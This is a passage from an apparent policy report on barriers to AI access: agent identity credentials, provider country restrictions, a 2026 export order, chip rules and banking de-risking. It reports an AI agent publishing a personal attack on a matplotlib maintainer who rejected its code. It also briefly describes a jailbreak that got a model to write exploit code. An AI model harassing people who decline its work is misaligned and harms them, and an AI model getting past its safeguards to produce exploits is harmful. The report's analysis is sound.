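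The law firm A&O Shearman, which Just Security cites, advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. Organisations with staff in Washington can do this much more easily. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left out would need another legal ground for a challenge.

Officials have some good reasons to keep the benchmark and the list of partners secret. Developers could train a model to pass a published benchmark, or to score just below the threshold, and hackers could use a list of partners to choose whose accounts to steal. Neither reason applies to the eligibility rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations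 from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), accepted that some portions might have to stay secret.

In October the White House and several leading AI companies published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

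### Do thresholds leave small labs alone?

Supporters of these laws often reply that the thresholds are too high to affect small developers. The table compares this claim with each case.

| Rule | Who is covered | Permission needed before release? | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Yes, in practice | Covered, with a lighter procedure for apps that call a filed model |
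| India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | Platforms offering untested or unreliable models | Yes, for two weeks | Covered by the text, exempt according to a minister |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above about 10^23 operations, and large modifications | No | A few covered, with fewer duties for open-source models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations | No | Not covered |
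| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Not covered |
| US federal review | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Not in law, but developers have treated it that way | Probably not covered, but unable to confirm it |

The reply is correct for California and New York, because a lab that can spend $140 million on one training run is not small. It is mostly correct for the EU too. The exceptions there are university groups, start-ups with a few hundred thousand dollars for computing, and people who heavily adapt small models, and their obligations are mainly paperwork. The rules will cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

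China's system has no compute threshold, and India's advisory had none, so the reply does not apply to either. But Chinese developers can use the lighter registration, and 105 apps had done so by the end of 2024. This suggests that a compulsory system can make some room for small companies without a compute threshold.

As far as anyone can tell, US federal reviews have not kept small developers from releasing their models. The models known to have gone through review came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no small lab has reported that officials held up its release. But small developers are usually customers of those companies, and a threshold that exempts their own models does not give them early access to the larger companies' models. Suppose two start-ups sell security testing, and only one was among the 20 or so companies with access to GPT-5.6 in June. For 13 days, only that start-up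 could use OpenAI's newest model on its clients' software. If that happened with four major models a year, it would have the better tool for 52 days, or one day in seven.

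## Who could get an identity credential for an AI agent?

A start-up using a strong model, whether from OpenAI or downloaded as open weights, may want the model to shop, book or write code on other people's websites. Those websites can block it, but a credential showing whom the agent acts for gives them a reason to let it in. Companies and standards bodies are working on several designs, which differ in who can get a credential and who decides which credentials are accepted.

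### Buying a flight through an agent

Suppose a freelance programmer wants an agent to buy a return flight to New York for at most $600. If the programmer gives the agent a credit card number and the password to an airline account, the airline can't tell the agent from its owner, and only the wording of the instructions stops the agent from spending $6,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for logging in to websites, calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which the agent identifies itself and proves whose permission it has.

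South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how delegation could work. For the flight, it would take four steps:

1. An issuer vouches for the programmer. This could be an email provider, an employer or a firm that has checked a passport.
2. The programmer signs a digital statement that names the agent and limits what it may do, for example to one airline, $600 and the next three days.
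3. The agent signs its request to the airline with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge a signature with it.
4. The airline's website checks the signature, the limits and whether the programmer has withdrawn the permission. It also checks whether it accepts the issuer.

An honest programmer whose issuer is not on the airline's list fails at the last step, even if every signature is genuine.

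South and colleagues would build agent credentials on OAuth, the system that already lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without learning their password. OAuth works well when one company controls both the agent and the services it uses. It is harder to use when the agent delegates to a second agent to compare fares, because the airline then has to trace the permission through both. According to South, withdrawing a permission that several agents have passed along is still largely unsolved.

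NIST has guidelines for identity checks on people and a project on software and AI identity. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the project lists the lack of a standard format for such chains as an obstacle for companies that want to use agents.

### The main designs

| Design | What the website learns | Who decides which credentials count | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | Who gave the agent permission, and its limits | Each website, by choosing which login providers to accept | OAuth is in wide use; the version for agents is a proposal |
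| Signed web traffic | Which web address the agent belongs to | Each website, or the hosting company whose list it uses | In use, but optional and still a draft standard |
| Payment schemes | That a buyer approved a purchase | Presumably the payment companies that run the scheme | Several competing protocols, at least one an early draft |
| Proof of personhood | That a real human stands behind an account | Websites, and anyone who accredits issuers | Some private issuers operate; the largest joint scheme was not live in July |

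Signed web traffic, usually called Web Bot Auth, needs no issuer. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. A valid signature proves only that whoever controls the address published the key. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The airline would learn where the programmer's agent came from, but not whether it had permission to spend $600. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that Web Bot Auth still needs a standard format for delegation.

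Anyone with a web address can sign, but websites choose which addresses to trust. Few will study thousands of unfamiliar addresses, and many will presumably rely on a list. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for a large share of websites, keeps one. When it opened the list to agents that act for individual users in August 2025, the first four it added were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the company Block (Lee, in *The age of agents*).

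Operators apply through a form. Their agent must identify itself honestly and behave well, for example by obeying a site's rules for automated visitors. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the dashboard marks a declined application "Rejected" but does not show the reason, so the applicant has to ask support.

An agent on the list may still be blocked. Itdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots* reports that, from 15 September 2026, new websites on Cloudflare block agents from pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the default setting. This applies to the bot ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for a user. An agent that identifies itself honestly can therefore be easier to block.

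The payment schemes concentrate on proving what the buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, splits the programmer's approval into two signed records. An "intent mandate" contains the general instruction, in this case a return flight under $600, and a "cart mandate" approves a particular ticket. If the programmer authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the ticket meets the conditions exactly. *Provable Authority* (2026) also lists a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to shops. Mastercard's version was a 0.1 draft, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

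A personhood credential proves that a human is behind an account without naming the person. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who helped propose such credentials in 2024, describes four ways an issuer can establish this (DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*). The issuer can scan part of the applicant's body, check a government document, ask other people to vouch for the applicant, or rely on a device that its manufacturer can authenticate. World, possibly the best-known private issuer, scans people's irises.

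In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A website that already knows a visitor from logins or past purchases would issue anonymous tokens, which the visitor's agent could present elsewhere (Galilee, Papper and Galloni, *Building an open Agentic Internet*). PACT was not live at the end of July, according to Manic's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026).

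### Who might be left out

Most claims about exclusion from these schemes are predictions. The critics infer them from the rules and do not name any applicants that an issuer rejected.

People who run open-source agents on their own computers have no company to vouch for them. The makers of the software can't solve this by including a signing key, because anyone could copy it and pose as the agent. But each user could sign with their own key, since Web Bot Auth requires only a web address. This is an improvement for small operators because many agents now identify themselves by publishing a list of their IP addresses, and Meunier and Major point out that buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

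The user would still have to persuade Cloudflare or individual websites to recognise the key. It is easier to run the agent's browser through a listed company such as Browserbase, which signs the traffic, but then the user depends on that company. Goose is evidence that open-source agents can get onto Cloudflare's list, although Block had staff to handle the application.

Researchers who run many short-lived agents could hit limits designed to stop spam. Under Web Bot Auth, one key can sign for a thousand agents, but the agents then share a reputation, so a website can block them all because of one. Personhood credentials suit this work even less, because each issuer gives a person only one. If a researcher sent 200 agents to a website to study how it treats different shoppers, they would appear to be one visitor arriving 200 times. Token schemes may also cap how many tokens each person gets.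 If the cap were 100 a day and each agent used one token at each of 20 websites, the researcher could run only five agents a day.

An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several websites, which would have excluded small projects such as a doctoral student's bot that made 200. Cloudflare's 2026 requirements no longer include this minimum.

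*The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (rud.is, 2026) is a first-hand account by a security researcher who has scanned large parts of the internet to measure what is connected to it. It reports that websites obstruct software that doesn't look like a browser, and predicts that PACT will make this worse because a scanner has no logins or purchases for an issuer to vouch for. The same would apply to web archives, tools that collect news feeds, people with old hardware and users of Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. PACT's announcement, which the post quotes, acknowledged that "smaller bot operators, independent developers" and users of less common browsers might find access harder.

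Each proof of personhood fails different people. DiResta notes that fingerprints can fade with manual labour and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. Document checks bring back the errors of identity proofing and exclude anyone without an accepted document. Vouching is hard for newcomers, dissidents and isolated people, and device checks exclude anyone whose phone the issuer doesn't support. An issuer would exclude fewer people by accepting several kinds of proof.

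Others would choose not to use credentials. In a survey DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of people were willing to use them for finance or health care, but only about a quarter were willing to on social media.

Payment schemes would probably exclude the people and firms that payment companies already don't serve. A shop that accepts only cash and mobile money would need a payment company that supports one of the protocols before agents could buy from it. Small agent developers' freedom will depend on the rules the card networks write for them. A protocol called KYAPay combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so that an agent can sign up with a service it has never used. This would help a programmer without an airline account, but only after they passed the identity check. Galilee and colleagues point to x402, an open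 standard that lets agents pay merchants directly, as another option.

### What happened at matplotlib

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a potential minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

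The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh. It had found his personal website, commented on his other work, and called him weak, defensive and insecure. Shambaugh couldn't trace the owner. He wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible". The operator later came forward anonymously, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's later account.

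It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh called it autonomous, and the operator described very little supervision. But a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could know this without seeing its instructions.

Supporters of credentials see a problem in Shambaugh having nobody to hold responsible. A credential could have given Shambaugh a person to complain to, or an issuer who could cancel the agent's permissions. It would not have got the code accepted, because matplotlib had reserved the task for humans, and it would not have stopped the agent from writing on its own blog.

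Only the strictest kind of credential would have led Shambaugh to the agent's operator, and the designs easiest for an honest hobbyist to use would have helped least. A Web Bot Auth signature would have led to a web address, which the operator could abandon for another. A delegation tied to an anonymous email account would have led only to that account, and a personhood credential would have shown that some human was involved without revealing which one. Shambaugh would have needed a credential whose issuer knew the operator's legal identity and was willing to disclose it. GitHub, which hosts the project, would also have had to refuse agents without such a credential.

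Personhood credentials are easier to justify where the harm comes from one person pretending to be many. The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel cancelled a new logo after an online backlash, and one analysis found that bots had written 44.5 per cent of the posts in the first 24 hours. Limiting each person to one credential would make such campaigns harder if the issuer enforced the limit. According to DiResta, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human.

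### Would a few companies decide who may use the web?

Websites used to decide for themselves which bots to block. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* argues that Cloudflare can now decide this for a significant part of the web, and that it has a conflict of interest because it is entering the AI business. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signing standard but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company "the arbiter and on-ramp". DiResta similarly warns that personhood credentials could create a "personhood oligopoly" in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life.

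According to rud.is, this could happen without anybody planning it, because not having a token becomes more suspicious as more people have one. Suppose a website has 900 honest visitors and 100 abusive ones a day, and only honest visitors have tokens.

| Honest visitors with a token | Honest visitors without one | Abusive visitors without one | Abusive share of those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
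| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

When few people have tokens, a website that blocked everyone without one would lose 810 honest visitors, which is a good reason not to do it. When nearly everyone has a token, it would lose only nine. Blocking those nine would do the website almost no harm, even though they have done nothing different.

The signal would be weaker if abusers could buy tokens, and rud.is predicts a market in them. The obvious defence is to issue tokens only to approved devices. Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal to let websites check whether visitors' software was trustworthy, raised the same concern about control. The Chromium browser team shelved it after heavy public criticism.

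Galilee and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, share the fear that "a handful of stacks" could end up owning identity and payments. They respond that Cloudflare builds on open standards and website owners choose their own identity providers and payment companies. They also write that Cloudflare sits "in the middle of all of this by design".

Cloudflare has proposed a common format for lists of agents, which anyone could publish, so that websites could choose among many curators. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Cloudflare developed the format with Amazon in October 2025, and that Vercel, Shopify and Visa have also adopted Web Bot Auth. An open format makes competing lists possible but doesn't give websites a reason to look for them. The critics' fear seems well founded for websites that never change their default settings, and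 weaker for large shops and publishers, which have the resources to decide for themselves.

Anonymity would limit what the operator of a list could do. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early draft from July, proposes that an organisation called an anchor should vet each agent's operator and issue a credential. A website would learn that the anchor had approved the agent, but not which agent it was. The website could refuse everyone an anchor had approved, but it could not use the credential to block one small competitor, one critic or one abuser.

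The anchor would still decide whom to approve. Rescorla and Barnes mention several possible conditions, such as having a registered company, owning a domain name or paying $100. Requiring a registered company would exclude almost every hobbyist, while requiring a domain name would exclude very few. A $100 payment would probably deter some students.

Agents need credentials that work nearly everywhere, which is easiest to arrange with only a few anchors. Rescorla and Barnes also describe a system with many anchors that follow common rules, as certificate authorities do for secure websites. An operator refused by one anchor could then apply to another, if websites accepted credentials from both.

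## How much depends on a developer's country or nationality?

Issuers of agent credentials, compute providers and AI companies may all ask for a passport, and the outcome can depend on which country issued it. A developer's country can be an obstacle in four ways. The developer may have no document that the checker accepts, live somewhere the company doesn't serve, hold a nationality that a law or a company excludes, or have no card or registered company to pay with. Developers can fix only some of these problems themselves. A Kenyan without a passport can apply for one, but a developer in Ethiopia can't change which countries Anthropic serves.

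### No accepted document

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered, so at most about 400 million are adults. In most regions nearly every adult has some form of ID. The exception is Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80 per cent do, up from 72 per cent in 2017. In nine countries in the region, the share is below 70 per cent.

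Probably very few of these adults write software. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, based on 2021 figures, found that adults without ID in low-income countries were more likely to be poor, rural and out of work, with primary schooling or less. They were also more likely to be under 25, a common age for a first programming project. Women were 8 percentage points less likely than men to have an ID, and in Niger the gap has since reached 20 points. The most common reasons for having no ID were the documents required (46 per cent), the distance to a registration office (44 per cent) and the cost (40 per cent).

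More developers will have an ID that the checker can't use. At least 14 countries issue identity cards on paper, and about 375 million people live in countries that keep identity records mostly on paper, so a company abroad has little to compare a card with. A passport avoids some of these problems. Because it prints the holder's name in Latin letters, it would probably have prevented the mismatch that Chenchaohsun suspected between a Chinese-language card and an English-language account. But where distance and cost already keep people from getting an identity card, a passport is likely to be even harder to get.

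### No service in the country

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where developers may use their models. The table shows the United Nations members missing from OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, Google's list for its Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*.

| Not served by | Countries |
|---|---|
| All three companies | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
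| OpenAI and Anthropic | Venezuela |
| Google and Anthropic | Afghanistan, Myanmar |
| Anthropic only | Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen |

The seven countries in the first row have roughly 1.7 billion people, most of them in China. The other 14 have about half a billion, so choosing Anthropic's list over OpenAI's makes little difference to the world total. The choice matters much more for Africa, which has nine of the 11 countries that only Anthropic leaves out, including Ethiopia and DR Congo, two of the continent's four most populous countries.

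American law can't fully explain Anthropic's restrictions, because OpenAI and Google are also American and both serve Ethiopia and DR Congo. Anthropic attributes its restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but its list doesn't include reasons for particular countries. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November 2026 versions of the list and found them identical.

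The lists are based on where people are, not their nationality. A Nigerian researcher who spends a month in Mali isn't allowed to use Claude there. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that connect from unlisted places. Google is a little more flexible and suggests that developers outside its list try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in other countries to reach its models, that Chinese law could compel them to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's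 output to train rival models. According to Meduza, Anthropic also bars employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if they work elsewhere.

These reasons fit China much better than Ethiopia, but the rule applies to every unsupported region. Anthropic will serve a freelance programmer in Nairobi who has a Kenyan passport and a working payment card, but not if she works remotely for a software company registered in Addis Ababa or for a Kenyan subsidiary that the company owns. A large multinational could probably route the work through another subsidiary or negotiate, but a six-person firm probably couldn't do either.

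### The order of 12 June 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule against any nationality. The US government imposed one on Anthropic for 18 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. That Friday afternoon it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export or re-export the two models or to transfer them within the United States. The requirement covered every location abroad and every foreign person inside the country, and the letter threatened financial and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order extended to the company's own foreign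 employees.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

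Anthropic thought this was a misunderstanding. It reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but it named the models, so others can easily repeat them. The company still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

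The effect on users depended little on who was right about the jailbreak. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models kept working.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing partners outside the United States waited longer than the chosen American ones, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on their access. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique.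 As a result, Fable 5 interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

If Anthropic had had a nationality check, it could have cut off only foreigners that Friday evening, and most Americans would not have noticed. American customers therefore have a good reason to want such a check, which would protect them from orders aimed at other people. A foreign developer gains nothing from it, because they would lose the model under an order like this one whether or not the company could tell who is foreign.

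The check might make things worse for foreigners. When Fable 5 became unavailable, the customers who lost it included American companies that had built products on it, and both Anthropic and the government had a strong reason to settle quickly. An order that affected only foreigners would have annoyed far fewer people in Washington and might have lasted longer. This is a guess, because the only such order so far affected everyone, but the incentive is fairly clear. A precise check would have spared Americans in June, but it would also make the next order easier to issue, so the usual assumption that more precise checks harm fewer innocent people may be wrong.

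An ordinary identity check wouldn't be precise enough. Anthropic and OpenAI accept driving licences, which generally don't show citizenship. A passport does, but American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a company relying on passports could wrongly cut off an engineer with an Indian passport and a US green card. A company preparing for another order would have to ask for immigration papers as well.

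Smaller companies that build on the models might have to ask about nationality too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises businesses to work out which of their employees, contractors and affiliates are foreign nationals, and whether any of their software sends requests to a controlled model. This is tedious for a bank with a personnel department, but a two-person company that sells a writing tool built on Claude may know only its users' email addresses. Its only safe options under a similar order would be to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did, or to switch the tool to another model.

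### Russian passports and Claude

In October 2026 nationality became an issue again, this time without any government order. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. The most detailed came from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work and personal projects. Anthropic blocked the account immediately after the subscriber uploaded a Russian passport, without explanation and two days after taking a subscription payment. Other people with Russian documents described similar experiences in Georgia and Armenia. New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia are all on Anthropic's list of supported countries.

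One of the users in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic's security team. It said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" on the account that violated the usage policy and that staff had reviewed them, but it didn't say what the signals were. Another user appealed without success and could only download old chats.

No one has shown that nationality alone caused the suspensions. The timing and the number of similar accounts point towards it, but Anthropic's published policy doesn't mention citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the same check even though China is also missing from the list. Meduza says Anthropic has not commented on the complaints, and Tech Times UK reported the next day that the company had still not addressed them.

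Several other explanations fit Anthropic's published rules. A Russian abroad may work for a company registered in Russia, which is enough for a ban. Someone who emigrated recently may have used Claude from inside Russia through a VPN, which hides the user's location. Anthropic was acting against such accounts at about the same time. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that users in Russia began losing their accounts on 1 October, including the head of e-commerce at the internet company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

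Proof of residence may also matter. Meduza describes bans on people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit elsewhere. A visa or a rented flat in Tbilisi may satisfy the local authorities, but a Russian passport may still be Anthropic's strongest evidence of where the customer belongs. If so, Anthropic is using the passport as evidence of location, and a student or freelancer on a temporary visa will have more trouble than an executive with a residence permit. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing pass rates for Russian passport holders and other applicants in the same supported countries.

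OpenAI's position is no clearer. In a thread on its developer forum, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether holding a Russian passport ruled people out regardless of where they lived. No one from the company answered. Another user pointed out that Persona's system has a category for Russian internal passports, which suggests that it can read them, and that the advice on OpenAI's help page amounted to "try it and see". Trying is risky because the check may allow only one attempt.

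### No way to pay

A developer with an accepted passport in a supported country still has to pay an American company in dollars. According to eTrade for all, a trade and development website, the World Bank's 2025 survey found that 79 per cent of adults worldwide have a financial account, as do 75 per cent in low- and middle-income economies. These figures include mobile money accounts, which let people send and receive money by phone but often don't come with a card that works abroad, so the share who could pay for a foreign subscription is lower, perhaps much lower.

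Algeria is on all three companies' lists. But according to Evertry, Claude's checkout rejects many cards from the country's two domestic payment systems, CIB and Edahabia, because they don't support recurring payments in dollars. Evertry sells a workaround, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but its account is plausible because domestic card systems in many countries aren't set up for foreign purchases.

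People who have moved to another country can have trouble paying. Anthropic tells customers whose cards fail to check that the card is from a supported billing location and that the billing address matches the country. A Pakistani student who has just arrived in Germany may have a German address and a Pakistani bank card, an ordinary situation that looks like one of the most common signs of card fraud.

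An identity check can also involve a payment card. During the failed verification, OpenAI's payment processor put a $5 hold on Chenchaohsun's card. An OpenAI employee said the hold would drop off on its own. It isn't clear whether someone without a card could have started the check.

Having no registered company matters less for ordinary access, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let individuals verify themselves. It matters for the most capable cybersecurity models, which only organisations can get, and would matter for any compute rule that required proof of incorporation. Where registration is slow or expensive, a competent team may work for years without registering.

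### Chip exports and the end of the tiers

Rules on chip exports also sort developers by country, although they would affect most developers only indirectly. On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes restrictions that varied with the risk US officials saw in each place. The top tier held 18 close allies, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, were in the bottom tier. Nearly all other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, were in between.

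The middle tier had a quota for each country. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, officials would presume they should approve export licences until a country had received its allocation of chips, and would refuse them after that. The most important exception for small buyers was for orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, which the Biden White House said would need no licence and would not count towards a country's quota. A university in Lagos buying 16 chips would have been far below that limit. The quota would have affected companies planning large data centres in the region, and therefore the local start-ups that hoped to rent from them.

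We will never know how much damage this would have done, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The framework was still in the regulations in early 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investors' newsletter, reports that the chip rule of November 2026 removed it.

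In between, the Commerce Department drafted a replacement export rule that sorted shipments by size instead of by country. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have been in the most lenient class. The draft was submitted to other agencies for review in late February 2026 and disappeared from the government's tracking site in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A US official said it had never been more than an early draft. For a small lab in a poor country, it was probably the best of the American designs, since it would have treated an order of 500 chips for Nairobi much like one for Oslo.

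The November rule again based restrictions on country. As Morrison Foerster explains, it restored licence requirements for three groups of countries that the US had restricted before it introduced the tiers, and added Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia on the grounds that chips sent there might be diverted. The older groups include Pakistan and much of the Middle East. India, Kenya and Nigeria are not among the older groups or the additions, so their buyers are better off than they would have been under the 2025 quotas.

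A Brazilian cloud company is at a disadvantage to an American one even in Brazil, at least on paper. If both want to put the same chips into data centres in São Paulo, only the Brazilian company's supplier needs a US licence, because the rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. The supplier may well get the licence, but the Brazilian company will wait longer and can't promise its customers a delivery date. If this pushes it out of the market, a start-up in São Paulo can still rent chips locally, but only from an American provider, and it will be subject to whatever identity checks American providers have to run. The rule requires licences for foreign buyers to keep Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, but that aim doesn't require treating an established Brazilian university as a greater diversion risk than the local branch of an American company.

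### Price and chip supply

There is little good evidence of how these barriers have affected universities and start-ups in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. The 2025 quotas never took full effect, and the November rule is just over two weeks old. The available evidence is a handful of individual accounts, such as those of the Indian developer whose tax card failed OpenAI's check and the Algerians whose cards don't work. These accounts show how the barriers operate, but they are too few to show how many people are stopped.

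Price is almost certainly the larger obstacle for most people. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its average income is below roughly $1,100 a year. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 22 per cent of that threshold but only about 0.3 per cent of the average income in the United States, which is above $80,000. Renting a single H100 continuously at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, more than the average person in a low-income country earns in a year. Software developers earn well above the average, but their universities often can't pay such bills either.

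A student in Dhaka can rent a chip in Virginia, so developers with an internet connection depend less on the local chip supply as long as renting is easy. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed an identity check on every foreign cloud customer, which would affect people who have no chips nearby and must rent from abroad.

Grants, free tiers, discounts and cheap open-weight models help with price, but a discount does nothing for a programmer in Addis Ababa who wants Claude, or for a Russian in Wellington whose account Anthropic has closed. Far fewer people are excluded by country or nationality than by price, and many of them can switch to another company. But developers who have saved up or won a grant have already overcome the largest obstacle, and they are the most likely to run into a country restriction. OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries both include every African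 member of the United Nations. If either company adopted Anthropic's list, Ethiopian and Congolese developers would lose one of their two remaining strong American alternatives.

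## What did identity checks in banking and welfare do to honest people?

Banks were turning people away because of their country or line of business long before AI companies asked for passports. Egan and Heim modelled their compute scheme on banks' checks, so banking is the closest guide to what compulsory checks might do to honest AI customers. Banking has decades of evidence but hardly any experiments. In welfare, researchers in India ran an experiment on fingerprint checks for food rations.

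### How banks came to drop whole groups of customers

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Nearly all countries base their rules against it on 40 recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that the G7 countries established in 1989 (Ferwerda 2018, *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*). Banks have to identify their customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

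Governments did little to enforce these rules until after the financial crisis of 2008. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how enforcement then tightened. In December 2012 HSBC was fined $1.9 billion for money laundering, a record at the time. In June 2014 American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran; the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion. The US Department of Justice also made clear that it could bring any transaction that threatened the American financial system before an American court, wherever the transaction took place.

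After that, a customer who brought in a few thousand dollars a year was hardly worth even a small risk of a fine. The FATF wanted banks to judge and manage each customer's risk, but many found it cheaper to drop whole groups, including money-transfer firms, charities working abroad and banks in small or poor countries. The FATF defines this practice, known as de-risking, as ending or restricting relationships with customers "to avoid, rather than manage, risk".

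Banks also close individual accounts. According to the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, they sometimes do so after filing too many suspicious activity reports on a customer, although the reports "rarely catch actual wrongdoers". The customer may never learn why. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, says that American banks may explain a closure as long as they don't reveal that they filed such a report, but they don't have to. People whom OpenAI turns away are in much the same position, although OpenAI's own policy is not to give reasons.

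### The links between banks

Suppose a furniture maker in Bosnia sells tables to a shop in Chicago. The two firms' banks probably don't hold accounts with each other, so the payment goes through a correspondent bank, which holds deposits for other banks and moves money between countries for them. If the correspondent stops serving the Bosnian bank, that bank has to find another correspondent or send payments by a longer route.

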